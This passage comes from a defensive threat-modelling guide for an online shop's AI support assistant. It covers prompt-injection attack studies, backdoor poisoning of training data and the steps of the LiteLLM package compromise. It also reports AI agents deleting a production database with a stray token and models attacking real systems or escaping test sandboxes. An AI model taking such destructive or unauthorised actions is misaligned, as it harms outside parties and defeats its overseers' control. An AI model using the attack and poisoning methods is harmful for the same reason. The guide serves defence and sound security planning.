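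The attackers in this study had large computing budgets, and the automated attacks on detectors could see the detector's confidence score. A customer of the shop would have neither advantage. The tests also differed between defences, so the table can't be used to rank them. It does show that a low score against fixed attacks reveals little about how a defence handles adaptive ones. In *AutoDojo*, a second group's test of PIGuard, the detector blocked every fixed attack on one model but let 28% through when the attacker could adapt on a small budget.

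Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers, so the shop can run one on incoming tickets, as long as nobody relies on it to prevent theft. Support tickets are also hard for a detector to classify because many legitimate ones contain instructions.

### What newer models achieve

Models have become much harder to inject since those tests. In the public competition run by the security company Gray Swan, 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times, or about 3% of the time. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gray Swan has since repeated the contest. Its scenarios include data theft, data destruction and unintended payments, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). By autumn 2026, attacks reused from the contest succeeded less than 1% of the time against recent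 Gemini models and some Claude models.

Laboratories publish their own test results in system cards, the documents that describe how they tested a model. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives OpenAI's figures from August 2026. An automated attacker's direct injections succeeded about 0.05% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. Indirect injections succeeded between 2.94% and 3.77% of the time, depending on the version, and Sol had the highest rate. When the shop considers tickets, the indirect rates matter more, but it would be easy to quote the direct rate by mistake.

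Readers can also draw different conclusions from the same system card. Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on an external Gray Swan injection benchmark. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* objects that the model and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking injections, and that the card gave this little prominence beneath a reassuring headline. A provider should look for the test closest to its own product, such as one for coding, browsing or reading documents, and check whether the result includes safeguards that its own account will have.

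In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether the low contest scores meant the problem was nearly solved. They built 100 scenarios in which a model uses tools to complete a user's task. The attacker controls part of the last tool result and tries to trigger one unrelated tool call. Sixteen AI agents work on each attack in eight teams, sharing notes and their best attempts. Each agent gets 20 tries, for 320 in total.

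With Google's Gemini 4 Argon as the attacker, the models resisted in these percentages of scenarios:

| Model under attack | After 150 tries | After 320 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
| Kimi K3 | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1% | 1% |

The last three are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They do well on ordinary benchmarks, so a provider that chooses a model by general ability could pick one with almost no resistance to a determined attacker.

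The attacker's strength mattered as much as the number of tries. When weaker Gemini models ran the attack, Gemini 4 Argon resisted for 150 tries in every scenario. A provider that tested only with those attackers could have recorded no successful attacks.

The attacks may look more successful in this experiment than they would be against a finished product. Kurakin and colleagues switched off the Gemini defences that operate outside the model, and they chose mostly harmless target actions so that a model couldn't pass just by recognising something dangerous. The harmless actions make the results more relevant to the shop, however. Looking up an order or emailing a customer is routine work for the support assistant, so the model has little basis for flagging such a request as suspicious.

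A smaller comparison tested Gemini 3.6 Flash with Google's external defences on. The attacking agents, this time using a weaker model, succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios within 25 tries. An existing public attack tool succeeded in 2.

### Designs that separate instructions from data

Another group of defences accepts that a model may follow planted text and restricts what can happen next. CaMeL, a design from researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, divides the work:

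1. One model sees only the user's request and writes a short program of the tool calls needed to fulfil it.
2. A second model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted content and extracts particular values, such as a date or an address.
3. Ordinary software runs the program, keeps track of where each value came from and checks a set of rules before every tool call.

Suppose a customer asks the support assistant where their parcel is. The program would look up the order and write a reply. A planted ticket could corrupt the wording of that reply, but it couldn't add a step that emails the order to someone else, because the model that planned the steps never received the ticket as input.

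This protection requires someone to write the rules, and it works poorly for tasks whose steps depend on what the content says, such as "do whatever this email asks". It also treats the user's request as trusted. That suits a personal assistant, whose user is the person it should protect, but the shop's customers may be attackers. CaMeL would do little to stop a customer from asking for an undeserved refund, so the shop would still need limits in the refund tool.

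Meta's Agents Rule of Two, published in October 2025, is a design rule that a team can apply without special software. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- It processes untrusted input.
- It can reach sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate with the outside.

If the task needs all three properties, the agent shouldn't act without supervision, such as a person's approval. The rule resembles Willison's three conditions, but its third property includes making changes as well as communicating. It therefore covers a refund triggered by prompt injection, which Willison's conditions leave out because no data leaves the shop.

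The support assistant has all three properties. It has to read what customers type, and customers expect it to act for them, so its access to private data is the easiest property to reduce. If the search returned only the signed-in customer's tickets and the order lookup returned only their orders, a successful injection would expose one customer's data instead of everyone's. The assistant would still handle private data, and the shop would have to decide whether refunds need an employee's approval.

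According to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), it is still unknown how well CaMeL and similar designs would resist a strong test using the kind of attack that defeated the filters. The paper sets out such a test, in which the attacker knows the system's rules and adapts to them, perhaps by disguising where a value came from or persuading a person to approve a harmful action. It also proposes measuring how much useful work the agent still completes and how often it asks for approval, since people who receive constant requests tend to stop reading them.

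### What a provider can claim

A provider can't truthfully claim that its product is immune to prompt injection because, as Nasr and colleagues point out, a test can fail to break a defence but can never prove it robust. Willison notes that vendors often claim their products catch "95% of attacks", which is a failing grade in web security, where an attacker can keep trying until something works.

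The provider can report what a test found, if it also describes the attacker. For example, the shop might write, "In November, with the ticket filter on, an automated attacker succeeded in six of 40 scenarios. It had 150 tries in each." A reader can then judge whether real attackers are likely to try harder.

Claims about ordinary software can be firmer. If the server deletes every image from a reply before sending it, no injected text will make the browser load one, and a developer can verify this by reading and testing the code. The shop should base its most important claims on controls like this.

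OWASP takes a similar position with its seven layers of protection. The first two make a successful injection less likely by training and instructing the model and by filtering its inputs and outputs. The other five limit the harm through approvals, monitoring and permissions. OWASP considers no single layer sufficient and advises providers to assume that injections can get through the first two.

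The threat model therefore shouldn't assume that "the model will refuse." With that assumption, the shop's team could exclude almost every threat that begins with a ticket, and one successful email would make all those exclusions wrong. The entry should instead assume that the model has followed the attacker's instructions and describe what the rest of the product allows.

### The entry for the support assistant

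The shop writes one entry for tickets and another for the chat window. The entries list controls the shop plans to add, since the current design has none of them.

| | Indirect injection through a ticket | Direct injection through the chat |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Anyone who can email the support address | A signed-in customer |
| Way in | The search returns a planted passage, and the server adds it to the model's input (steps 3 and 4) | The customer types instructions (step 1) |
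| Conditions | The search covers everyone's tickets, the tools reach every order, and data can leave by email or in an image address | The tools reach every order, and nothing outside the model checks whether a refund is due |
| Effect | A customer's details reach the attacker, or a customer receives a false answer | The attacker gets an undeserved refund or another customer's details |
| Cross-reference | Extraction, tool-use abuse | Extraction, tool-use abuse |
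| Main controls | Search only the customer's own tickets and public help pages. Remove images and outside links from replies. Send email only to the customer's confirmed address | Return only the customer's own orders. Check refunds against the shop's rules in the refund tool |
| Supporting controls | Filter new tickets, label each passage with its source and log which passages the model received | Limit the number of messages per account and monitor repeated refund requests |
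| Test | Plant a harmless instruction in one test account's ticket and ask about the same topic from another. The search must not return it | Ask for another test account's order and for a refund that breaks the rules. The tools must reject both |
| What remains | A forged sender address could place a planted ticket in a customer's own account and lead to a false answer | The customer may get the model to produce embarrassing text |

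Tests of the main controls shouldn't depend on whether the model happens to comply. A tester can skip the model and give the server a prepared output at step 6, such as an email to an unknown address or a reply containing an outside image. The server should block it every time, and a single failure means the control is broken. The shop can run these tests automatically whenever its code changes.

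Adaptive attacks on the model need a separate test, which produces a success rate instead of a pass or fail result. The testers should know how the filter works and have enough tries to learn from their failures. An outsider could do much the same by opening a customer account and pasting draft passages into the chat before emailing one as a ticket.

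## Supply chain poisoning: data, models, packages and tools from outside

A prompt injection reaches the model while the product is running, but a supply chain attacker may have poisoned a component months earlier, before the provider chose its suppliers. The support assistant depends on a language model trained on text the shop has never seen, a downloaded embedding model, and software packages written by strangers. It also searches tickets that anyone can create.

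Published lists often split these threats up. OWASP's 2026 top ten for language model applications has separate categories for supply chain risks, data and model poisoning, and weaknesses in embeddings, as SC Media reports. A provider can keep them in one attack class, provided it checks every link in the chain:

| Link | Who can tamper with it | What tampering can do | Which products it affects |
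|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Anyone whose web pages the developer collects, or who supplies fine-tuning examples | Plant a hidden behaviour or a bias | All, but only a provider that trains or fine-tunes can inspect any of the data |
| Pretrained weights | The developer, or anyone who takes over the account that publishes them | The same, without touching the training data | All, but a provider with a hosted model can't check the files |
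| Model files | The same people | Run code on the computer that loads the file | Self-run and adapted models |
| Software packages | The maintainers, or anyone who steals their passwords or keys | Steal secrets or change what the server does | All |
| Retrieval documents | Anyone who can write to a source | Make the product repeat false facts | Any product with retrieval |
| Outside tools and skills | The author or operator | Return false results, run code or add instructions for the model | Any product that connects to them |

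### The 250-document study

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The model otherwise behaves normally, so ordinary tests can easily miss the backdoor. Earlier studies of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data. On that assumption, larger models would be harder to poison, because they train on more text and the attacker would have to supply more of it.

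*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this. The researchers, mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each training set. Each document started with ordinary text, followed by a trigger and then gibberish. An attack counted as successful if the trigger made the trained model produce gibberish.

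A hundred poisoned documents weren't enough, but 250 worked at every model size. Those 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training data for the largest models, which had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

Fine-tuning gave a similar result. The team fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. They saw the same pattern when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service.

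People often quote the figure of 250 without its conditions. Anthropic limits the finding to simple backdoors that trigger "low-stakes behaviors". *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* adds that the pretraining test involved gibberish, not data theft, and that the largest model was much smaller than today's leading ones. Souly and colleagues started with the poisoned documents already in the training set and did not test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model from English to German.

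### Later tests of poisoned training data

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied how later training affects a more dangerous behaviour. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned, and then used only clean data to turn them into agents. The trigger was a file path containing a certain company's name, which was meant to make the agent download and run a program from the attacker's server.

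The backdoor survived, and when given 32 tries at each test request, the largest model produced the attacker's command at least once for 92.7% of requests, compared with 13.1% for the smallest. When the trigger was a rare string of characters, the largest model did so for only 10.5% of requests. The poisoned models scored about as well as clean ones on ordinary benchmarks, so a provider couldn't have found the backdoor by testing general ability.

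At 0.1% of the dataset, this attack used about 100 million poisoned tokens, far more than the roughly 420,000 in the 2025 study's 250 documents. Some attacks still succeeded at 0.0005%, or roughly 500,000 tokens, but Hu and colleagues measured shares of a fixed dataset and did not test whether a constant number of documents is enough. A threat model therefore shouldn't claim that 250 documents can make an agent run an attacker's program.

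Larger models aren't always easier to poison, either. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) tested a different aim, making models favour one named entity over another by planting comments in public discussions. Fine-tuning removed more of this bias in larger models. A model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of it, and one with 1.3 billion kept under 15%.

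The percentage of poisoned data still matters for some kinds of damage. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) found that a model gets worse at predicting clean text as the poisoned share of its training data grows. An attacker who wants to make a model worse in general therefore faces a different task from one who wants to plant a single hidden behaviour.

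The shop uses a hosted model and can't inspect its training data. Fine-tuning a model on old tickets would create a more immediate problem, because every customer could then write training examples. Souly's fine-tuning results suggest that a few bad tickets would not get lost among thousands of good ones, and *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports that diluting poisoned fine-tuning data can strengthen its effect.

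### Weights and the files that hold them

An attacker who controls the account that publishes a model can replace the weights directly, without poisoning the training data. They can also publish an altered copy under a similar name and wait for someone to download it.

Loading a model file can also run an attacker's code. Many older models are saved in pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects. A pickle file can contain commands that Python carries out while loading it, before the model has processed any input. The safetensors format avoids this by storing only the model's weights and a description of how they are arranged. Some models also come with their own code, which the provider has to review separately.

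Safetensors doesn't protect against altered weights. If someone changed the weights of the shop's embedding model, the file could still load safely, but the model could place an attacker's tickets close to common questions, so the search would return them more often. The shop should get the file from the original developer, record its checksum (a short code that changes if the file changes) and load it in a process that can't access the shop's passwords.

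### How an attacker released a malicious version of LiteLLM

LiteLLM is an open-source package that lets software call many companies' models through one interface. On 21 October 2026, an attacker used the project's own release system to publish a malicious version, 1.107.0. Two of LiteLLM's staff, Jensen and Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, explain how it happened:

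1. In May, a configuration file in a public code repository exposed the master key to an internal platform for running agents. Staff removed the file and noted that the key needed revoking, but nobody revoked it.
2. On 10 October, the attacker used the key to enter the platform. There they found an access token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's account on GitHub. The platform needed a token to propose code changes, but this one gave control of every repository.
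3. The attacker ran automated jobs in internal repositories to collect more secrets, including tokens belonging to two engineers.
4. They tried to get approval for a change to the release system. When that failed, they used the owner's token to switch off the restrictions, and made the system fetch its code from a malicious repository.
5. They started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another.

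A release normally needed approval from an account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. Staff had relaxed that rule the same week to speed up bug fixes, so any two engineers could publish. The attacker could have used the owner's token to remove the rule anyway, but Jensen and Wang think the attacker used separate tokens to look less suspicious in the logs.

The malicious version of LiteLLM stayed on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, for under two hours. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that people downloaded it about 49,000 times in that period, citing figures from the security company Wiz. The malware collected passwords and keys, and it ran whenever Python started on the machine, even for programs that never used LiteLLM. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen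 Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models they gave access to.

If the shop's server had installed this version, the attacker could have taken the service account's password and read every order directly. The controls on the model's output wouldn't have helped, because the attack doesn't involve the model.

It was LiteLLM's second compromise of the year. In March, someone uploaded two malicious versions to PyPI, bypassing the project's release system. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) traces the likely cause to Trivy, a security scanner that the project ran during its builds. The security company JFrog found that the build script always installed the newest version of Trivy without verifying a checksum. When attackers released a malicious Trivy, LiteLLM's build downloaded it automatically.

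Some victims in March may never have chosen to install LiteLLM, because agent frameworks and tool servers could install it as a dependency. Users of the official container image were not affected, because the image fixed the exact version of each package. The shop can also pin its packages by listing exact versions and checksums for all of them, including those that other packages install.

The shop could also wait a week before installing new releases. Both LiteLLM attacks came to light within hours, so a week's delay would have avoided them. But waiting also delays security fixes, and LiteLLM warns that a published fix can show attackers how to exploit systems that haven't installed it yet. The shop's rule therefore needs an exception for urgent fixes, and a named person who decides when to use it.

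### Outside tools and agent skills

A tool server offers functions that a model can call, often through a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). A skill is a folder of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads for a particular task. Either can contain malicious code, like any other package. Both also add text to the model's input, so an author can put instructions in a tool's description without changing its code. Under the filing rule, a corrupted tool package is filed under poisoning, with a cross-reference to prompt injection.

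Pinning works for a tool that the provider installs, but not for one that someone else runs on their own server, because the operator can change what the tool does at any time. The provider can save a copy of the description it approved and disconnect the tool if the description changes, but this won't detect a change in the tool's code.

The team should also check who can add tools. In April 2026, OX Security reported a weakness in Anthropic's MCP software. According to LiteLLM, the software ran whatever command it received when starting a local tool server. With software like that, anyone who can add a tool may be able to run any program on the machine.

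The support assistant uses no skills or outside tool servers, but its email tool relies on an outside email service, which could read the messages or falsely report sending them. The shop can record this as a small exposure and reopen the entry if anyone proposes installing a tool from a marketplace.

### Documents that contain false facts

Retrieval documents are the easiest part of the supply chain to poison, because the attacker doesn't need to influence training. Suppose the shop accepts returns for 30 days, and someone emails the support address saying, "Thanks for confirming that returns are free for 90 days." The nightly job indexes the ticket, and the next day the assistant tells another customer that they have 90 days. The shop may have to honour that answer, as the airline did when its chatbot got its bereavement policy wrong.

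A fake support phone number could do more damage. Customers who asked how to reach a person would see the fake number on the shop's own website, and whoever answered could ask for their card details. Removing links from replies wouldn't prevent this, because a phone number is plain text.

Neither ticket contains an instruction, so a prompt injection filter has nothing to detect. A model with perfect resistance to injection could still repeat the false fact, because it is supposed to answer from the passages it receives. A customer who misremembers the returns policy can cause the same error by accident.

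The shop therefore has to decide which sources the assistant should trust for which questions. The assistant can rely on help pages for policies and contact details. It can use a customer's tickets as evidence of what that customer reported, but not of what the shop allows. This only works if the help pages are reliable, so a second person should approve changes to them.

### What signatures, provenance records, lists and scans establish

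Suppliers offer several kinds of evidence that a component is genuine or safe. Each answers a narrower question than its name may suggest:

| Evidence | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Digital signature | Someone with access to the signing key or system signed this exact file, and nobody has changed it since | Whether that person was authorised, and whether the contents are safe |
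| Provenance record | Which build system produced the file, and from what source code | Whether someone had tampered with the code or the build system |
| Bill of materials | Which components the supplier lists, usually with versions | Whether the list is complete and the components are safe |
| Scan | The scanner found nothing that it recognises as harmful | New malware, and backdoors hidden in the weights |

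A signature could have revealed more about the March attack on LiteLLM than about the October one. The March attacker bypassed the release system, so a user who could check where the packages came from might have spotted the forgery. LiteLLM later added build provenance so that users could confirm a release was genuine. The October release was genuine in that sense, because LiteLLM's own system "built, signed and published" it, as the company put it. A provenance record might have exposed the malicious repository, but only if it covered the code that the system fetched and the user knew which repository to expect.

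LiteLLM has since replaced its stored signing key with keyless signing, which ties each signature to the identity of the build system. This leaves no long-lived key to steal, but attackers could still misuse the build system, as they did in October.

A valid signature on a model shows who released the weights and that nobody has altered them since, but not that the training data were clean. If a developer unknowingly trained on poisoned web pages, its signature would still be valid.

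Filters on training data have limits too. Hu and colleagues wrote much of their poison as ordinary technical documents, with no chat format for a filter to recognise. Developers also select data by quality, which can remove some poison by chance. But harmful examples can be well written, and *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection* (2026) points out that this selection is meant to improve model performance.

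A bill of materials is most useful after an incident elsewhere. In May 2026, attackers published malicious versions of more than 170 JavaScript packages and two Python ones, including the AI company Mistral's. LiteLLM could tell its users that they were safe, because its code didn't use Mistral's package. A provider without an up-to-date list of its components has to search every server before it can give the same answer.

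### When a supplier discloses little

A study of AI supply chains by Plexal and GCSCC (2026) found that organisations increasingly rely on components outside their direct control, which makes the components' origins hard to trace. TechInformed reports that the US National Security Agency and its allies, in their guidance, tell organisations to identify their suppliers' subcontractors and require bills of materials, or equivalent documents, for both software and AI. A small online shop can ask a large model company for this information but may not get much of it.

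The entry should then record what the shop needed, what it asked for, and what it still doesn't know. For the hosted language model, it could look like this:

| Part of the entry | What the shop writes |
|---|---|
| Requirement | The supplier screens its training data, tests each model for backdoors and gives notice before changing the version we use |
| Evidence requested | A description of the data sources and screening, backdoor test results, bills of materials and a promise to report security incidents |
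| Evidence received | A system card, a contract clause on incidents and a fixed model version with 60 days' notice of withdrawal. The supplier declined to describe its data sources or backdoor tests |
| Accepted gap | We can't tell whether the model contains a backdoor |
| What limits the harm | The tools enforce each customer's permissions and the refund rules, whatever the model's output |
| Acceptance | The platform lead's name, the date and a review in six months, or sooner if the model changes or the supplier reports an incident |

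Writing "no evidence of poisoning" in the fourth row would be misleading, since the shop had no way to look for any. The fifth row relies on controls the shop already plans for prompt injection. They should work here too, because a backdoor and an injected instruction both have to act through the model's output.

The platform lead shouldn't accept the gap until those controls exist, because a backdoor could do much more harm without them.

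### The poisoning entry for the support assistant

The hosted model has its own entry above. The shop writes two more, one for false facts and one for the software and model files on its server. As with the injection entries, the controls are planned.

| | False facts in retrieved documents | Malicious package or model file |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Anyone who can email the support address, or an employee who can edit runbooks or help pages | Anyone who can publish a version of a package or model that the shop downloads |
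| Way in | The nightly job indexes the false text, and the search returns it (steps 3 and 4) | A developer or an automated build installs the file on the server |
| Conditions | The search covers everyone's tickets, and the model's input doesn't separate policies from customers' claims | The shop doesn't pin versions, and the server holds the service account's password |
| Effect | Customers receive a wrong policy or a fraudulent telephone number | The attacker reads every order, issues refunds or alters the search results |
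| Cross-reference | None | Extraction, tool-use abuse |
| Main controls | Search only the customer's own tickets and public help pages. Take policies and contact details only from help pages, and have a second person approve changes to them | Pin every version and checksum. Use safetensors for the embedding model. Give each process only the passwords it needs |
| Supporting controls | Label each passage with its source and compare a sample of replies with the help pages every week | Wait a week before routine updates, keep a bill of materials and scan new files |
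| Test | Put a false returns period in one test account's ticket and ask about returns from another. The search must not return the ticket | Change one byte in a copy of a package and of the model file. The build must reject both |
| What remains | A customer can put a false policy in their own ticket, and the assistant may repeat it to them | A malicious release may go unnoticed for more than a week, or someone may approve it as an urgent fix |

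The false-fact entry has no cross-reference because the wrong answer is itself the harm. The remaining risk in that column still deserves some thought, since a dishonest customer could save the assistant's reply and demand that the shop honour it. The server could make this less likely by displaying policy text directly from the help page instead of letting the model rephrase it.

After deleting a false ticket and its passages, the shop can search its logs for the customers who received the false answer, but the logs go back only 30 days. If a fake telephone number goes unnoticed for six weeks, the shop can't identify the customers who received it in the first 12 days or so, and will have to warn everyone who used the assistant.

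## Tool-use abuse: what a model can do with the permissions it holds

A false answer from the support assistant usually does harm only once a customer relies on it, but a refund or an email takes effect as soon as the server runs the tool. The shop therefore also has to work out what the assistant can do and whose authority it uses.

### How a tool call works

A language model only produces text, and other software turns some of that text into actions. Suppose a customer asks the support assistant for a refund on a broken lamp:

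1. The server puts a description of each tool into the model's input, including the arguments (details) it needs. The refund tool needs an order number and an amount.
2. The model's output names the refund tool and fills in the arguments, such as order 1042 and 35 dollars.
3. The server checks the format and sends the request to the payment system, using the shop's service account.
4. The payment system checks whether that account may make refunds. It may, so the customer gets the money.
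5. The server adds the result to the model's input, and the next output may call another tool.

The model never receives the account's password. It affects the outcome only through its choice of tool and arguments, so the shop can prevent many harmful calls by accepting fewer arguments from the model. For example, the planned limit on the email tool can have the server fill in the customer's confirmed address, so the model no longer supplies one.

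The customer's identity should also come from the login session. If the order lookup checked the order against a customer number from the model's output, a call containing another customer's number and one of that customer's orders would pass.

### The confused deputy

In the support assistant, both the model and the server can be a confused deputy, a trusted component that uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. The server is one because it sends every order lookup under the service account, no matter who is asking.

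The model's account is allowed to read every order, so no component breaks its own rules when the model shows a customer someone else's order. This can happen when a thief enters another customer's order number or when an honest customer mistypes one digit.

The OWASP AI Exchange recommends asking what a model can read, disclose, modify or trigger, "and with whose privileges". For the shop, it is best if the model acts with the customer's own privileges. The server can pass the customer's identity to the order system, which then refuses requests for other people's orders.

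That works because customers have few rights. A finance director's assistant needs fewer rights than the director, at least while it reads outsiders' email.

### Harmful calls with and without an attacker

Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* describes an agent that can be "working as designed" while taking steps that a person would probably not approve. An attacker may have steered it there with injected text, but an unclear request or a reckless attempt to finish the task can have the same result. The cause matters because it determines which controls help, apart from limits in the tool itself:

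| Cause | Example | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker steers the agent | A planted ticket leads the assistant to refund an order that isn't due a refund | Keep other people's tickets out of the search |
| The request is ambiguous | A customer with two lamp orders writes "refund the lamp", and the assistant refunds both | Ask the customer to confirm the item and amount |
| The agent pursues its task recklessly | The refund tool rejects 300 dollars, so the model's output asks for 150 dollars twice | Stop after a rejection and pass the request to an employee |

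A filter on incoming text can't catch an ambiguous request or an agent's reckless workaround, because the customer wrote nothing malicious. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage with no attacker. Cyera sells security software, so it has an interest in the problem, but one well-documented case shows how such damage happens.

### PocketOS: a deleted database

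In April 2026, PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, was using the coding agent Cursor with the model Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the product for trying out changes. The founder, Jer Crane, told PC Gamer that the agent ran into a "credential mismatch" and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume, which nobody had asked it to do.

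The agent needed a token, a string of characters that works like a password, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token only to add and remove web domains, according to Crane's account in The Daily WTF. The agent used it to delete the production database and its backups in nine seconds, with a single request to the cloud provider, Railway. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* puts the resulting outage at 30 hours. Railway later restored the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026).

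Abdelwahab gives Railway's own explanation in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The token gave access to everything in the account. Railway offered tokens with narrower access, but its website didn't make clear which to choose. Customers who deleted a volume through the website had 48 hours to undo it, while a deletion through the API was immediate and permanent. Railway has since added the same delay to the API.

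A list of the tools PocketOS gave its agent would not have included this token. An agent that can run commands on a computer can potentially use every credential saved there, so the threat model has to list those credentials too.

### Excess functions, permissions and autonomy

OWASP (2026) includes excessive agency among the main risks for applications built on language models. An agent has excessive agency if it can do more than its job requires, which can happen in three ways:

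- Excess functions: The agent can perform actions it doesn't need. The PocketOS agent could delete storage volumes, and the support assistant can write to any email address.
- Excess permissions: A necessary action reaches too much. The support assistant has to look up orders, but its service account can read everyone's.
- Excess autonomy: The agent can take a serious step without anyone's agreement. Railway's API deleted the volume without asking for confirmation, and the shop pays refunds without an employee's approval.

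It makes sense to remove unneeded functions first, because nobody can misuse a tool that has been removed, and removing it creates no extra work for staff. Narrower permissions come next, and approvals can cover the serious actions that remain.

Permissions can also widen over time, especially when a company is rushing to adopt AI. In October 2026, attackers stole $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. They used fake job interviews and one of Binance's internal AI tools, according to *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (Cabral, 2026). A month later, co-CEO He Yi said Binance had loosened some staff permissions during that year's AI push, according to *Binance Tightens Employee Access After This Year's AI Push* (EconoTimes, 2026). Binance now plans to give employees only the information their jobs require.

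### The test environment that was not isolated

Anthropic tests how well its models can attack computers. In one kind of exercise, the model must break into a fictional target and retrieve a piece of secret information. An outside partner, Irregular, built the exercises, and the models were told in their prompts that they were in a simulation with no internet access.

The machines did have internet access. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between the two companies that neither noticed for months. Anthropic's fuller assessment from September 2026 covers four incidents in which models entered real organisations' systems. One model attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target. Another, Mythos 5, published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems.

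A threat model would list "the test environment has no internet access" as an assumption, and other decisions depended on it. Anthropic had switched off its usual cybersecurity safeguards to measure what the models could do, a step it considers safe only in a contained environment. The prompts also set no limits on which systems the models could attack. When the assumption turned out to be false, there was little else to stop the models from reaching outsiders' computers.

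A checkable version would be, "No test machine can connect to an outside address. Before each run, a script tries to connect and cancels the run if it connects." Anthropic says similar measures could have helped: testing every route to the internet, monitoring the logs live and stating which systems are in scope.

In its July report, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, partly because the models had written in their reasoning that they were in a simulation. By its September report, it had concluded that this reasoning was biased and that the models had been reckless.

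The researchers replayed the runs with altered details. Mythos 5 continued its attack even when they made it clearer that the systems were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when they added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, so stating the scope would probably have helped with at least one of the models.

The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* treats the incidents as a fault in the evaluation supply chain rather than four separate model failures. Anthropic agrees that proper isolation would have prevented them, but expects its models to behave well even when isolation fails. A separate incident supports the second point. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access in a test,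 and the model still took unauthorised actions.

Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, when nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack. But in its follow-up tests, which used simulated software and data engineering tasks that were impossible without crossing a boundary, Mythos 5 tried to cross it in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. These rates don't predict how often the problem occurs in real products, but it isn't confined to security exercises. A provider that changes models should review its threat model's entry on reckless actions.

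### Limits, credentials and sandboxes

A limit in the code that runs a tool doesn't depend on the model, but it can still leave gaps. The shop's 200-dollar limit applies to each refund, not the total, so it would allow ten refunds in a row. Some limits cover only one route, as when Railway delayed deletions on its website but not through its API. If the payment system responds slowly and the server retries the request, the customer may also receive two refunds unless the payment system recognises the repeat.

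Some providers leave it to users to set limits on their agents. OECD's *Binance Launches Agent OS Allowing AI Agents to Trade* (2026) describes a platform on which AI agents trade cryptocurrency with no built-in loss limit, although users can set limits on their subaccounts. The provider of such a product should record "users set a sensible limit" as an assumption and check how many do.

Short-lived credentials expire after minutes or hours, so a copy left in a file soon becomes useless. The leaked key in the October attack on LiteLLM still worked after five months. But PocketOS lost its database in nine seconds, too quickly for any practical expiry time to have prevented it, so credentials also need a narrow scope, such as access to only one customer's orders.

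Railway now offers agents a connection with short-lived tokens, a fixed set of tools and access only to the projects a user selects. An agent can still misuse a tool it is supposed to have, so Abdelwahab's claim that with these predefined tools "it's not possible for an agent to go rogue" goes too far.

A sandbox is an isolated environment where an agent can run code without reaching other systems. Anthropic found that a configuration mistake can leave the sandbox open. A model may also break out, and in July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment through a previously unknown software flaw.

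Even a boundary around a folder can fail. On Windows, a junction is a folder that points to another location, so a program that deletes the junction's contents may delete files elsewhere. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* reports a loss of this kind. Sandboxes also give little protection against misuse of tools meant to act on the outside world, such as the shop's refund tool.

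### Human approval and automated checks

Human approval means the software holds an action until a person agrees to it. The person can catch mistakes no rule anticipated, but only until approval fatigue sets in and they stop reading the requests.

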